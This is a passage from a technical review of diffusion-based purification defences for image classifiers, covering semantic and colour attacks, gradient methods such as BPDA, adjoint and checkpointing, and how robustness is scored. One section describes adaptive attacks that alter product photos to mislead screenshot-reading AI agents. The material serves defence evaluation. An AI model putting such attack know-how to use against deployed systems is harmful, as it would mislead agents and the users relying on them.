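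Dai and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to AdvDiff and the purifiers using the same diffusion models, but that can't be the main cause. They did use the same models on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, AdvDiff used a latent diffusion model, while DiffPure's standard version uses a different one that works on pixels, and accuracy fell almost as far.

### A defence that blocks gradients

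Dai and colleagues propose a defence that blurs the image and then restores it. The blur, which they call anti-aliasing, replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours. On ImageNet, these are the other 14 pixels in a three-by-five block. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-quality images (super-resolution) then rebuilds the detail in 15 steps, which makes the method much faster than DiffPure. A fine-tuned version learns to undo this particular blur.

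Blurring accounts for much of the robustness. On ImageNet, against AutoAttack (a standard suite of Lp-bounded attacks) at 8/255, accuracy was 55.9% with blurring alone, 41.2% with super-resolution alone and 67.6% with both. DiffPure scored 43.9%, and blurring its input first raised that to 65.3%.

The improvement against AdvDiff is real, but most attacks still succeed. The improvement against the latent attack is harder to credit to the defence. Its accuracy was 6 points above DiffPure's under attack but 7 points above on unattacked photographs, so the attack lowered its accuracy slightly more than DiffPure's. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that protection against unrestricted attacks still lags behind protection against perturbations. They also say that the purified images can have fairly low quality, and recommend using them mainly to detect attacks.

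The white-box results are not reliable evidence because the defence obfuscates gradients by design. Its blur is written with in-place operations, which overwrite values in memory so that the software can't trace a gradient through them. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage, and they computed attack gradients only through the super-resolution stage. Under those conditions, their defence scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10 and 66.9% on ImageNet, against 46.8% and 38.7% for DiffPure. But averaging neighbouring pixels is a fixed weighted sum with a simple, exact gradient, so an attacker can rewrite the filter in a few lines without the in-place operations. Dai and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can neutralize Gaussian blur, and the same ought to apply to their own filter, which is also linear.

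The AdvDiff and latent-attack results don't have this problem, because neither attack, as described, uses the purifier's gradient. But neither attack changes only colour. If an attacker turned a bus blue, it would most likely still be blue after purification, because averaging neighbouring pixels hardly changes a large area of uniform colour, and the super-resolution model works from the blurred image.

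### Colour and content attacks sent through DiffPure

Before diffusion purifiers existed, researchers tested semantic attacks on simpler defences. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeats the claim that colour and texture attacks generally remain effective against JPEG compression, adversarial training and feature squeezing (reducing the precision of pixel values). Fewer figures are available for diffusion purifiers.

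In the widest comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure against seven earlier or modified attacks and two versions of their own attack, ObjectAdv. The table, which omits two variants, gives each attack's percentage success rate against an undefended ResNet-50, using images made against that network, and against DiffPure.

| Attack | What it changes | Undefended ResNet-50 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
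| cAdv | Colours | 97.3 | 32.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours | 89.9 | 36.5 |
| ACA | Content, using Stable Diffusion | 90.0 | 38.9 |
| Latent attack | Latent of a photograph | 96.3 | 50.5 |
| AdvDiff | Whole picture, from scratch | 98.8 | 53.2 |
| VENOM | Content, guided by text | 98.7 | 55.2 |
| ObjectAdv | Main object only | 99.2 | 60.5 |

cAdv is the colourization attack of Bhattad and colleagues. ObjectAdv uses the internal attention maps of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to find the main object in a photograph. It rebuilds the photograph normally at first, then alters only the object during the last denoising steps, using a prompt that names a similar but wrong category.

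The colour attacks did worst against DiffPure, which is surprising if purification leaves colour unchanged. But Zhao and colleagues don't state which classifier they used with DiffPure or which network the attacker used, and the interpretation of the results depends on both.

If the two networks differed, the low figures may have little to do with purification. Colour-attack images made against ResNet-50 also transferred less well between undefended networks. cAdv succeeded on an average of 42.1% of images across six networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and Natural Color Fool on 54.6%, compared with 67.8% for the latent attack and 68.5% for AdvDiff.

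If DiffPure was protecting the same network the attacks were made for, purification did stop most of the colour attacks. ObjectAdv's results are slight evidence that it was. The attack succeeded more often against DiffPure than against any undefended network it was not made for, and its highest success rate on those networks was 56.0%. That would be odd if the attack had to transfer to a new network and also survive purification, unless DiffPure's own mistakes raised the success rate.

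A colour attack can fail even if the purifier preserves the colour change. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across the classifier's boundary. New detail from the purifier may then be enough to push it back. Adversarial perturbations can be fragile. When Dai and colleagues converted AutoAttack images to ordinary files with whole-number pixel values, about 38% stopped working. A colour attack that continued until the classifier was very confident in the wrong label might survive purification much more often, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

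DiffPure causes some errors even without an attack, which makes the table harder to interpret. In Nie and colleagues' tests, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 misclassified about 32% of unattacked ImageNet photographs, close to cAdv's success rate. Zhao and colleagues used a different set of 1,000 photographs and did not report an error rate for them without an attack, so readers cannot tell how many of cAdv's successes were due to the attack. DiffPure's errors on unattacked images may also partly explain why every attack succeeded more often against it than against two older defences in the same comparison, one of which only resizes and pads the image at random.

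The comparison also conflicts with the results of Dai and colleagues, who found AdvDiff far more damaging than the latent attack. After DiffPure, the classifier misclassified 75% of ImageNet images from AdvDiff and 41% from the latent attack. Zhao and colleagues found success rates of 53.2% for AdvDiff and 50.5% for the latent attack. The low accuracy on AdvDiff images therefore depends on details of the test that neither paper fully explains.

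There is less evidence on other semantic attacks. Zhao and colleagues mention SemanticAdv and two newer diffusion-based attacks, SemDiff and NatADiff, but do not test them against DiffPure. No purifier results turned up for those three, or for ReColorAdv, an older attack that recolours an image with a single smooth function. That leaves attribute changes such as added eyeglasses or different hair without a direct test.

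### Small changes to magnitude and phase

Purification did very well in the tests by Amerehi and Healy, whose attacks change an image's Fourier spectrum. The magnitude attack multiplies the strength of each wave by an adjustable factor, and the phase attack shifts each wave's position. Such changes could recolour a whole photograph, but these attacks are not semantic because a penalty on L2 size kept the changes so small that Amerehi and Healy had to magnify them 20 times to display them.

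The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with DiffPure's method at t* = 0.15.

| Classifier and attack | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, purified | Unattacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, magnitude | 13.0 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, phase | 12.7 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| ViT-B, magnitude | 1.9 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B, phase | 1.9 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-B, magnitude | 0.0 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
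| Swin-B, phase | 0.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |

After purification, accuracy was nearly the same for attacked and unattacked images. Combining both changes with a direct pixel change made little difference. Accuracy after purification was then 64.3% for ResNet-50 and 74.7% for ViT-B.

These were transferred attacks, since the formula they minimize includes the classifier's prediction but not the purifier. This makes Amerehi and Healy's comparison with adversarial training uneven. Against the magnitude attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 48.1% and purification scored 68.8%, but only the ResNet-50 faced an attack computed against the complete defence.

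### Checking that the label is still right

An attack without a norm limit can change what an image shows. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) points out that an unrestricted attack still has to preserve the original's meaning. Otherwise, the classifier may be correct when it disagrees with the supposed true label.

AdvDiff is especially exposed to this problem because the true label is the class that the attacker asked the generator to draw. The attack pushes each picture towards another class, and a strong enough push could turn a picture of a mushroom into one that actually shows the other class. Dai, Liang and Xiao call such pictures flipped-label examples and point out that they are included in the success rate, along with pictures too distorted to recognise. They argue that both are common with GANs and rare with AdvDiff, which makes only small changes at each step.

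Dai and colleagues don't report asking people to label the AdvDiff pictures in their purifier tests, so some of DiffPure's apparent failures could be pictures that no longer showed the requested class. That can't explain all the failures. On ImageNet, the same classifier gave the requested label to 42% of the pictures after the blur-and-restore defence, but only 25% after DiffPure, so many of the pictures DiffPure failed on must still have contained recognisable evidence of the class.

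With ObjectAdv, it can be hard to tell whether the finished image still shows the original object. In one example, Zhao and colleagues tried a wrong prompt on a lorikeet, naming a cockatoo, another kind of parrot. Using that prompt from the start deformed the bird. Switching prompts late in the process gave a more natural picture, but only someone who knows parrots could say whether it still shows a lorikeet.

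Zhao and colleagues also tried automatic image filters, including one that requires a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 22 decibels. PSNR measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel, with higher values meaning a closer match. With this filter, Natural Color Fool's success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 fell from 89.9% to 1.6%, and AdvDiff's fell from 98.8% to 1.2%. They conclude that many earlier attacks transfer between networks because they visually distort the image.

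This filter is the wrong test for semantic attacks. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a PSNR above 22 means an L2 distance below about 31, so the filter brings back the norm limit that these attacks abandon. The blue bus that fills a quarter of its photograph would score about 11 decibels and fail, although it is still clearly a bus. The filter is even less suitable for AdvDiff, which has no original photograph to match. A second filter, based on a realism score, reduced AdvDiff's success only to 85.2%, but a realistic image can still show the wrong class.

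Asking people to label the images is slower, but it directly checks whether each image shows its intended class. Song and colleagues took generated digits that fooled one adversarially trained classifier and whose labels annotators had confirmed, then tested five other classifiers on them. The attacked classifier got none of them right, while the others scored between 63.0% and 84.9%. A purifier test could likewise have people confirm the labels first, then purify only the confirmed images.

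### What transferred attacks can establish

If an image made without regard to the purifier is still misclassified after purification, the defence has a weakness, because an attacker who knows about the purifier can submit the same image or look for a more effective one. DiffPure's result against AdvDiff is therefore informative despite the uncertainty about labels. But the test needs a comparison with unattacked images, because purification can cause errors even without an attack.

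When purification stops a transferred attack, the conclusion is much weaker, because the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who takes the purifier into account. Nie and colleagues measured how loose that bound can be, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and perturbations of up to 4/255. With DiffPure, accuracy was 67.8% without an attack, 67.0% under a transferred attack and 40.9% under their adaptive attack.

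They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients and refines an image by trying changes and observing how the complete system responds. It reduced accuracy to 62.9%, so an attack with limited feedback from the purifier and classifier together lowered accuracy more than one with full knowledge of the classifier alone. DiffPure's 59.15% against the latent attack and Amerehi and Healy's results may also overstate robustness, since neither group optimized those images through the purifier.

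## Computing gradients through a purifier

Accuracy under a transferred attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack on the purifier and classifier together. Researchers have run such attacks many times on the same defence, DiffPure, with the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Their results range from 81% robust accuracy to below 44%, and most of this spread comes from how the attacker computed gradients. These attacks were all Lp-bounded, but a gradient-based colour attack also has to compute gradients through the purifier, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

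### A chain of a hundred steps

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + a · sign ∇L(x_i) )

L is the classifier's error on the purified image, a is a small step size, and Π projects the result back inside the perturbation limit. The update uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the gradient's length doesn't affect it, but many wrong signs send the attack in the wrong direction.

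To find ∇L, the attacker has to differentiate every denoising step. One step of length Δ is

x_next = x + ½ β Δ (x + 2 s(x, t)) + √(βΔ) · z

where s is the network's estimate of the score and z is fresh noise. The Jacobian of the step, the matrix that shows how each output value responds to each input value, is

J = I + ½ β Δ (I + 2 ∂s/∂x)

The noise z is simply added, so it drops out of J. For N steps, the chain rule gives

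∇L(x) = √α(t*) · J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Nᵀ g

where g is the gradient of the classifier's error at the purified image, and √α(t*) comes from the shrinking in the noising stage. At DiffPure's usual settings, N is 100 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

Software multiplies g by one factor at a time, starting with the last denoising step, without writing out the full matrices, which would each have 3,072 rows and columns even for a CIFAR-10 picture. Each multiplication needs the network's activations, the internal values it computed when it ran that step forwards. The usual approach stores the activations from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, as Nie and colleagues point out. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this approach on a purifier built from an energy-based model. With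 a single CIFAR-10 picture, their graphics processor ran out of memory after 150 of the purifier's 1,500 steps.

### BPDA treats the purifier as if it did nothing

BPDA is the simplest way around the memory limit. It usually replaces the product of Jacobians with the identity matrix, so it uses g unchanged as the gradient with respect to the input. Many earlier purification papers used BPDA as their strongest white-box attack.

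Against DiffPure, BPDA is only slightly more effective than an attack that ignores the purifier. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 81.45% robust accuracy under BPDA on CIFAR-10, and Du and colleagues measured 80.39%. In DiffPure's original evaluation, robust accuracy under a transferred attack was 89.6%.

The Gaussian example from the theory of purification suggests a reason. There, the derivative of the purified image with respect to the input is k, the fraction of a change that survives purification. At t* = 0.1, k is 99.9% along a broad direction such as overall brightness, so BPDA's identity approximation is almost exact. Along a direction in which clean images hardly vary (s = 0.01), k is 8%, and the identity overstates the gradient more than twelvefold. A BPDA attack would therefore use much of its small perturbation budget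 on fine patterns that the purifier will remove. By the same reasoning, BPDA should be much less misleading for attacks that change only broad colour, but none of the BPDA results here come from such an attack.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) gives a related explanation based on maps of how each purifier changes an unattacked image. Simple filters and JPEG compression barely change the image, while diffusion purifiers make structured changes, so the assumption that the purifier does nothing is a poor approximation for them. However, the maps don't measure gradients. A purifier that added the same large pattern to every image would still have the identity as its exact derivative.

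The attack results in the same study are stronger evidence. The attacks used ImageNet-style photographs, a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the attacker crafted every image against a three-step diffusion purifier before submitting it to the other purifiers. Images made with BPDA fooled the classifier on 77.6% of photographs behind an averaging filter and 54.2% behind JPEG compression, but only 15.8% behind DiffPure. When the same kind of attack used real gradients through the three-step purifier, its success rate against DiffPure was 63.6%. These are transfer results, so neither DiffPure figure measures its white-box robustness, but the difference between them shows how much the identity assumption weakens the attack.

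### The adjoint method runs the process backwards

To get real gradients with less memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores no activations, so its memory use stays constant however many denoising steps there are. It solves the denoising equation from the purified image back to the noisy image, and updates the gradient along the way with a second equation that contains the Jacobian of the denoising process.

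If the equation were solved exactly, this would give the true gradient. On a computer, the solver takes finite steps, so the images it reconstructs on the backward pass differ slightly from those the purifier produced on the forward pass. The method then evaluates the Jacobians at the wrong images, and the errors build up. Nie and colleagues state that the gradient is close to the true one if the solver's numerical error is small.

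Lee and Kim found that the resulting attack was weak. Using PGD with EOT against DiffPure, they measured 74.38% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the gradients described in the next section. They also tested SODEF, a defence that has no diffusion model and is small enough to differentiate directly. The classifier alone kept 53.69% accuracy under attack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attacker used the adjoint method, but accuracy was only 49.28% with direct gradients, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

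### Shorter chains and recomputed steps

Lee and Kim's alternative, the surrogate process, relies on a diffusion model's ability to remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker might replace 100 steps of 0.001 with 10 steps of 0.01, a chain short enough to differentiate in the ordinary way. The attacker uses the short chain only to craft the image, then tests that image against the full purifier.

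The surrogate gradient is exact, but for a slightly different purifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu measured how much this weakens an attack in *DiffBreak*, a 2025 re-examination of diffusion purification. When DiffPure took a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy was 43.75% under an attack with surrogate gradients and 39.45% under one with DiffPure's exact gradients. The difference is 11 images out of 256, so the surrogate is a good approximation.

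Checkpointing gives the gradient of the full process. It works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save the image after every step, but discard the activations.
2. Go back to the last step. Load the image that went into it and run that one step again, this time keeping the activations.
3. Multiply the current gradient by that step's Jacobian, then discard the activations.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the noisy image, and multiply by √α(t*).

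The saved images take up little memory. A hundred CIFAR-10 images come to about 300,000 numbers, or just over a megabyte. Computing the gradient takes longer, though, because every step runs forwards twice. In Du and colleagues' measurements, this roughly doubled the running time while memory use stayed constant.

Checkpointing does not itself approximate the gradient, but the second run of each step has to match the first exactly. Several published attacks seem not to have met this requirement.

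### The record on CIFAR-10

The table lists DiffPure's robust accuracy in roughly chronological order. All the white-box tests used a WideResNet-28-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and purified the finished image once. Kang and colleagues' attack is called DiffAttack. Liu and colleagues published theirs in 2025.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Transferred attack | 89.6% |
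| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, extra losses at intermediate steps | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack, checkpointing | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Adaptive-step PGD with EOT, checkpointing | 45.69% |

In 2023, Lee and Kim's surrogate made the one large correction to DiffPure's original result, lowering its robust accuracy by about 24 points. The best attacks since then have all left it between 43% and 49%. With 256 test images, the number Kassis and colleagues used, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the table doesn't support ranking these attacks.

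Lee and Kim also found that, with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with EOT, and they recommended PGD for testing purifiers. Kassis and colleagues later used AutoAttack to reduce accuracy to 48.05% in only 10 optimization steps, with 128 runs of the purifier for each gradient. This suggests that noisy gradients, more than the algorithm itself, had made AutoAttack weaker.

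In DiffAttack, Kang and colleagues added losses at intermediate steps because they suspected that the gradient of the final error vanishes or explodes over so many steps. These losses reward the attack for pushing the partly denoised image away from the noised version at the same noise level. To save memory, they processed the chain in segments. DiffAttack reduced robust accuracy to nearly 24 points below AutoAttack's original 70.64%. This gap is weak evidence that the extra losses help, because the original AutoAttack result used adjoint gradients. With corrected gradients and no extra losses, AutoAttack came within about a point of DiffAttack.

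Direct comparisons also show little benefit from DiffAttack's extra losses. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented DiffAttack with their own gradient code, and under a majority vote it did exactly as well as the plain attack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DiffAttack was weaker, leaving the DeiT-S classifier with 42.2% accuracy, compared with 32.8% under the plain attack. In the transfer tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, DiffAttack succeeded against DiffPure on 60.0% of photographs, compared with 63.6% for plain PGD with EOT.

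Du and colleagues had trouble confirming DiffAttack's original figure of 46.88% accuracy. When they ran its code, saved the attacked images and purified them again, accuracy was 55.49%. They warn that an attack can look too strong if attackers count it as a success the first time a random purification fails. How attackers count success can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, even when the gradients are right.

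### Faults in gradients that were supposed to be exact

Liu and colleagues' 62.11% is the odd one out among the later results, because they used checkpointing and should have had exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in the checkpointing code. Their headline comparison doesn't isolate this cause, since it also uses more purifier runs per gradient than earlier work typically did. A second comparison is more convincing. They repeated another of Liu and colleagues' tests with a more ordinary 10 runs per gradient, and accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. (This test counted an image as broken if any one of 20 final purifications failed.)

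They list several faults in earlier attacks and measured most of them on a single CIFAR-10 picture:

- **Mismatched time steps.** A widely used software library for solving stochastic differential equations stores time in a different number format from ordinary code. If the checkpointing code ignores this, rounding makes the second run of each step use slightly different times from the first. The relative error in the gradient passed 90% at t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at t* = 0.1.
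- **Too few EOT samples.** Attackers typically average 10 to 20 runs of the purifier. Repeated estimates of the same gradient kept getting closer together until about 64 runs.
- **Unreproduced noise.** The second run of a step should use the same random noise as the first. In DiffPure this hardly matters, since the noise drops out of the Jacobian, but it can matter in purifiers that use random numbers in other ways.
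- **Ignored guidance paths.** Some purifiers compare the image with the original input at every denoising step. The input then affects the result through every step, and earlier attacks followed only the path through the noisy starting image.

They found another fault in the code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on purifiers. The code ran the purifier forwards in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger, while still using the images from the small steps. At DiffHammer's own settings, the error was about as large as the gradient itself.

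These error figures do not determine the angle between the faulty gradient and the correct one. A relative error of 100% could mean that the two have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, or that the faulty gradient is close to zero. Kassis and colleagues interpret it as a gradient nearly at right angles to the correct one, but two gradients of equal length at right angles differ by 141%. For an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient, the useful measurement would be how many signs were wrong. Kassis and colleagues also infer that earlier work probably used the library with the rounding problem, but they do not show this for each attack.

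### Guided purifiers and the MimicDiffusion case

The ignored guidance paths produced the most dramatic failures. GDMP, a guided version of DiffPure, adds a term to each denoising step that pulls the image towards the input x:

− c · ∇ D(x̂, x)

Here x̂ is the partly denoised image, D measures its distance from x, and c sets the strength of the pull. The term is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software omits unless the programmer requests them.

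GDMP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell each time an attacker took more of the purifier into account. Kassis and colleagues measured 90.06% under an attack that ignored the purifier, 75.59% under BPDA, 24.53% with surrogate gradients and 19.53% with exact gradients that included the guidance. The last step lowered accuracy by only five percentage points, even though leaving out the guidance paths gave a relative gradient error of more than 10,000 on one picture. Kassis and colleagues call such a gradient essentially meaningless. But by their own account no earlier attack included guidance gradients, and the surrogate attack still defeated GDMP on about three quarters of the images, since a gradient with a very large error in length can still have enough correct signs for an attack to succeed.

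Dropping the second derivatives matters more for MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only as a guide. Guidance is then the only route from the input to the classifier, so an attacker whose software drops those derivatives has no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. With the guidance gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when a single failure in 128 purifications counted as a break, and 25.78% by majority vote.

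The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% overstates the effect of the gradients, because the scoring rule changed too. The majority vote is a fairer comparison because it usually favours the defender more than a single purification does, and the drop under it is still 67 points. MimicDiffusion also did worse in that test than DiffPure, which it was designed to improve on.

### Does an attack steer the score model?

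Kassis and colleagues also explain theoretically why purification fails. The usual argument for purification is that it projects any input back onto the set of natural images. Their theorem states that an attack with accurate gradients optimizes the entire denoising process, changing the score model's parameters at each step so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong. They conclude that the attack really targets the score model, not the classifier.

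Let M_y be the classifier's probability for the true label and x̂(0) the purified image. The attacker wants to raise Q(x), the average of 1 − M_y(x̂(0)) over the purifier's randomness. The proof has four steps:

1. Write Q(x) as a sum over all possible denoising paths. Each path contributes its probability, given x, multiplied by the classifier's probability of error at the end of it.
2. Differentiate with respect to x. Only the path probabilities depend on x, so the classifier's answers act as fixed weights.
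3. Rewrite the same average over the random noise instead of the paths. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on x, so the gradient moves inside the average: ∇Q = −E[∇ M_y(x̂(0))].
4. Estimate this by averaging N runs of the purifier. By the central limit theorem, the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

EOT is justified because, with smooth functions and enough runs, the plain average of the gradients points in the direction that most increases the expected error.

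The claim about the score model doesn't follow, because the network's weights never change during an attack. The theorem's "parameters" that depend on x mean only that the network's output depends on its input, which is true of any network. The idea that the attack bypasses the classifier comes from step 2. But step 3 describes the same gradient in the form that attackers compute, and the first factor in that chain is the classifier's gradient.

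The proof also doesn't establish how much an attacker can achieve within a given limit, which has to be measured experimentally. A purifier that turned every image into the same grey square would meet the proof's assumptions, but its gradient would be zero and no attack could change its output. The evidence for DiffPure's weakness is therefore its measured accuracy.

The proof also doesn't require the score model to make mistakes. In the Gaussian example the score is exact, and an attacker can still move the purified image by the fraction k of any change they make. The theorem therefore can't be used to tell whether an attack exploits errors in the network or makes changes that a perfect purifier would rightly preserve, such as turning a red bus blue. A better diffusion model would help against the first kind of attack but not the second.

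### Exact gradients and further checks in 2026

Du and colleagues' MEFA framework combines checkpointing with a separate stage that purifies the saved images again. They checked that its gradients matched directly computed ones to within about one part in a million. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 45.69% with one purification and 42.75% when they combined the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. Ordinary PGD gave similar accuracies of 43.53% and 41.76%.

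Exact gradients made a bigger difference in other settings. For L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 79.45% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. Under MEFA, it was 70.00% with one purification and 77.65% with 50. On ImageNet at 4/255, MEFA reduced accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had measured 40.9% with the adjoint method. Du and colleagues used only 100 photographs for the ImageNet test, but sampling alone can't explain so large a gap.

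Testing with BPDA can greatly overstate a purifier's robustness, as it did for the energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activation functions so that its gradients would be usable. Its accuracy over 50 purifications was 49.8% under a BPDA attack and 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers in front of AI agents that read screenshots. The agent had to choose the product a user had asked for from a shop page with five product photographs. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which a person would notice but which did not hide what the product was. The attacked purifiers included DC-4, a version of Pei, Lyu and colleagues' region-by-region method that uses four network evaluations, and a plain purifier with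 a fixed noise level of 0.2 that uses two. Exact gradients need much less computation when a purifier uses so few evaluations.

On 60 pages, DC-4 had 87.5% accuracy and the plain purifier had 85.0% against attackers who didn't know about the defence. An adaptive attack of 60 iterations through the purifier reduced these to 57.5% and 50.8%. Lin and colleagues then ran two checks on the attack.

The convergence check extended the attack from 60 to 180 iterations and added a restart on 20 pages. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but the plain purifier's fell from 95.0% to 80.0%. Sixty iterations were therefore too few for the plain purifier, and its 50.8% accuracy in the main test is probably too high. The 15-point drop can't simply be subtracted from that figure, because the starting accuracies in this check were far higher than those in the main test.

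The gradient-masking check increased the perturbation limit on 10 pages, since a working attack should not do worse when it has more room:

| Limit | DC-4 | Plain purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

Accuracy fell sharply at the largest limit, which suggests that the gradients are useful to the attack. But tripling the limit from 8/255 to 24/255 had almost no effect, and DC-4's accuracy rose slightly. That rise is half a page out of 10, so the check could detect a complete failure of the attack but not a moderate weakness. Lin and colleagues correctly describe their adaptive accuracies as upper bounds.

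### Signs of gradient obfuscation

A reader can check which parts of the defence the gradient passed through, because the reported robustness could be badly inflated if the attack used BPDA for a diffusion purifier, skipped the guidance or, like Dai and colleagues' evaluation, left out a filter that blocks gradients. Adjoint gradients call for similar caution. An evaluation with exact gradients should include a numerical check, such as Du and colleagues' comparison with directly computed gradients, because faulty checkpointing code runs without an error message.

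Large differences in measured accuracy between gradient methods are another warning. GDMP's accuracy ranged from 76% to 20% depending on the method. Only the lowest figure is informative about the defence, since every successful attack is a real failure whatever gradient produced it. If accuracy keeps falling with more iterations, restarts or EOT samples, the attack has not finished. Accuracy should fall steadily as the perturbation limit grows, and approach zero once the attacker can replace the image entirely. In the screenshot test it need not reach zero, because the attacker could alter only one of the five photographs.

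An attack with less information should also not do better than the white-box one. If random guessing or a transferred image succeeds where the gradient-based attack fails, adversarial examples exist and the gradient-based attack is missing them. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the gradients are accurate. In Nie and colleagues' ImageNet evaluation, the adaptive attack beat both the transferred attack and the gradient-free Square Attack by a wide margin, yet exact gradients lowered accuracy by a further 17 points.

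Some semantic attacks do not need gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, for example, searches randomly over hue and saturation, and an evaluator could run it on the purifier and classifier together. Each attempt would run the purifier once without differentiating through it, so faulty or missing gradients could not make the defence look stronger than it is.

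## Randomness and how an attack's success is counted

DiffPure adds fresh noise on every run, which complicates testing in two ways. It makes the attacker's gradients noisy, which averaging can fix. It also makes the classification of a finished attack image partly random, and better gradients don't change that. The reported accuracy of the same purifier can vary by tens of percentage points depending on how many times researchers purify each attacked image and what they count as a failure.

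### Averaging noisy gradients

Let φᵢ be the purifier with its i-th draw of random numbers, f the classifier, L the error and y the true label. EOT replaces the gradient from a single run with an average over N runs:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(φᵢ(x)), y )

Each step of the attack uses new noise, and the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

PGD's progress depends on how often each pixel's gradient has the correct sign. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across runs. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, a single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, while averaging 5 runs gives it 67% of the time, 20 runs 81% and 64 runs 95%. Even 58% can be enough to make progress, because the image has thousands of pixels and the attack takes many steps.

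Nie and colleagues increased N until DiffPure's accuracy stopped falling. This took 5 runs against L-infinity attacks and 20 against StAdv, a spatial attack that warps the image's geometry. N made little difference against L2 attacks. But their tests used adjoint gradients, and averaging removes only random error, not any systematic error in the method of differentiation. The plateau at 5 shows that more averaging didn't help that particular attack, but a more accurate one may well benefit from more runs. This would fit with the gradient estimates of Kassis and colleagues, which kept improving up to about 64 runs.

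### Three ways to score the same image

Suppose the classifier gets an attacked image wrong in 20% of purifications. If the system purifies the image once, the classifier labels it correctly 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the defence holds on all ten tries about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the system purifies it 11 times and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs at least six wrong labels, which happens about 1% of the time.

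The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

| Failure rate per purification | Correct on one try | Correct on all ten tries | Correct by 11-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

A vote makes the more common outcome more certain. It helps the defender when an image fails in fewer than half of its purifications and hurts when it fails in more than half. (The last column is slightly pessimistic, because wrong votes may be split between several labels.)

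For a whole test set, take S images and purify each one N times. Let Aⱼᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets the i-th purification of image j wrong, and 0 if it gets it right. The three accuracies are then:

Single-purification accuracy = 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ Aⱼ₁

Worst-case accuracy = 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aⱼᵢ

Majority-vote accuracy = 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ [the most common label for image j is not yⱼ]

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

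Single-purification accuracy suits a system that gives the attacker one chance. Averaging Aⱼᵢ over all N purifications gives the same expected value as purifying each image once, with less noise. Kassis and colleagues reject this average because a few fragile images could dominate it, but no image can lower it by more than 1/S.

Worst-case accuracy suits a system that lets the attacker try again, and N should match the number of tries. For a login page that blocks someone after ten failures, N would be ten. Spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can resubmit indefinitely, and any image with a failure rate above zero will eventually get through.

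Majority-vote accuracy suits a defender who can purify every input N times. Attackers can resubmit an image against a vote too. The image with a 20% failure rate beats a majority vote over 11 purifications on 1.2% of tries, so it has an even chance of succeeding within about 60 tries. It would practically never beat a vote over 101 purifications.

### DiffHammer's case for counting resubmissions

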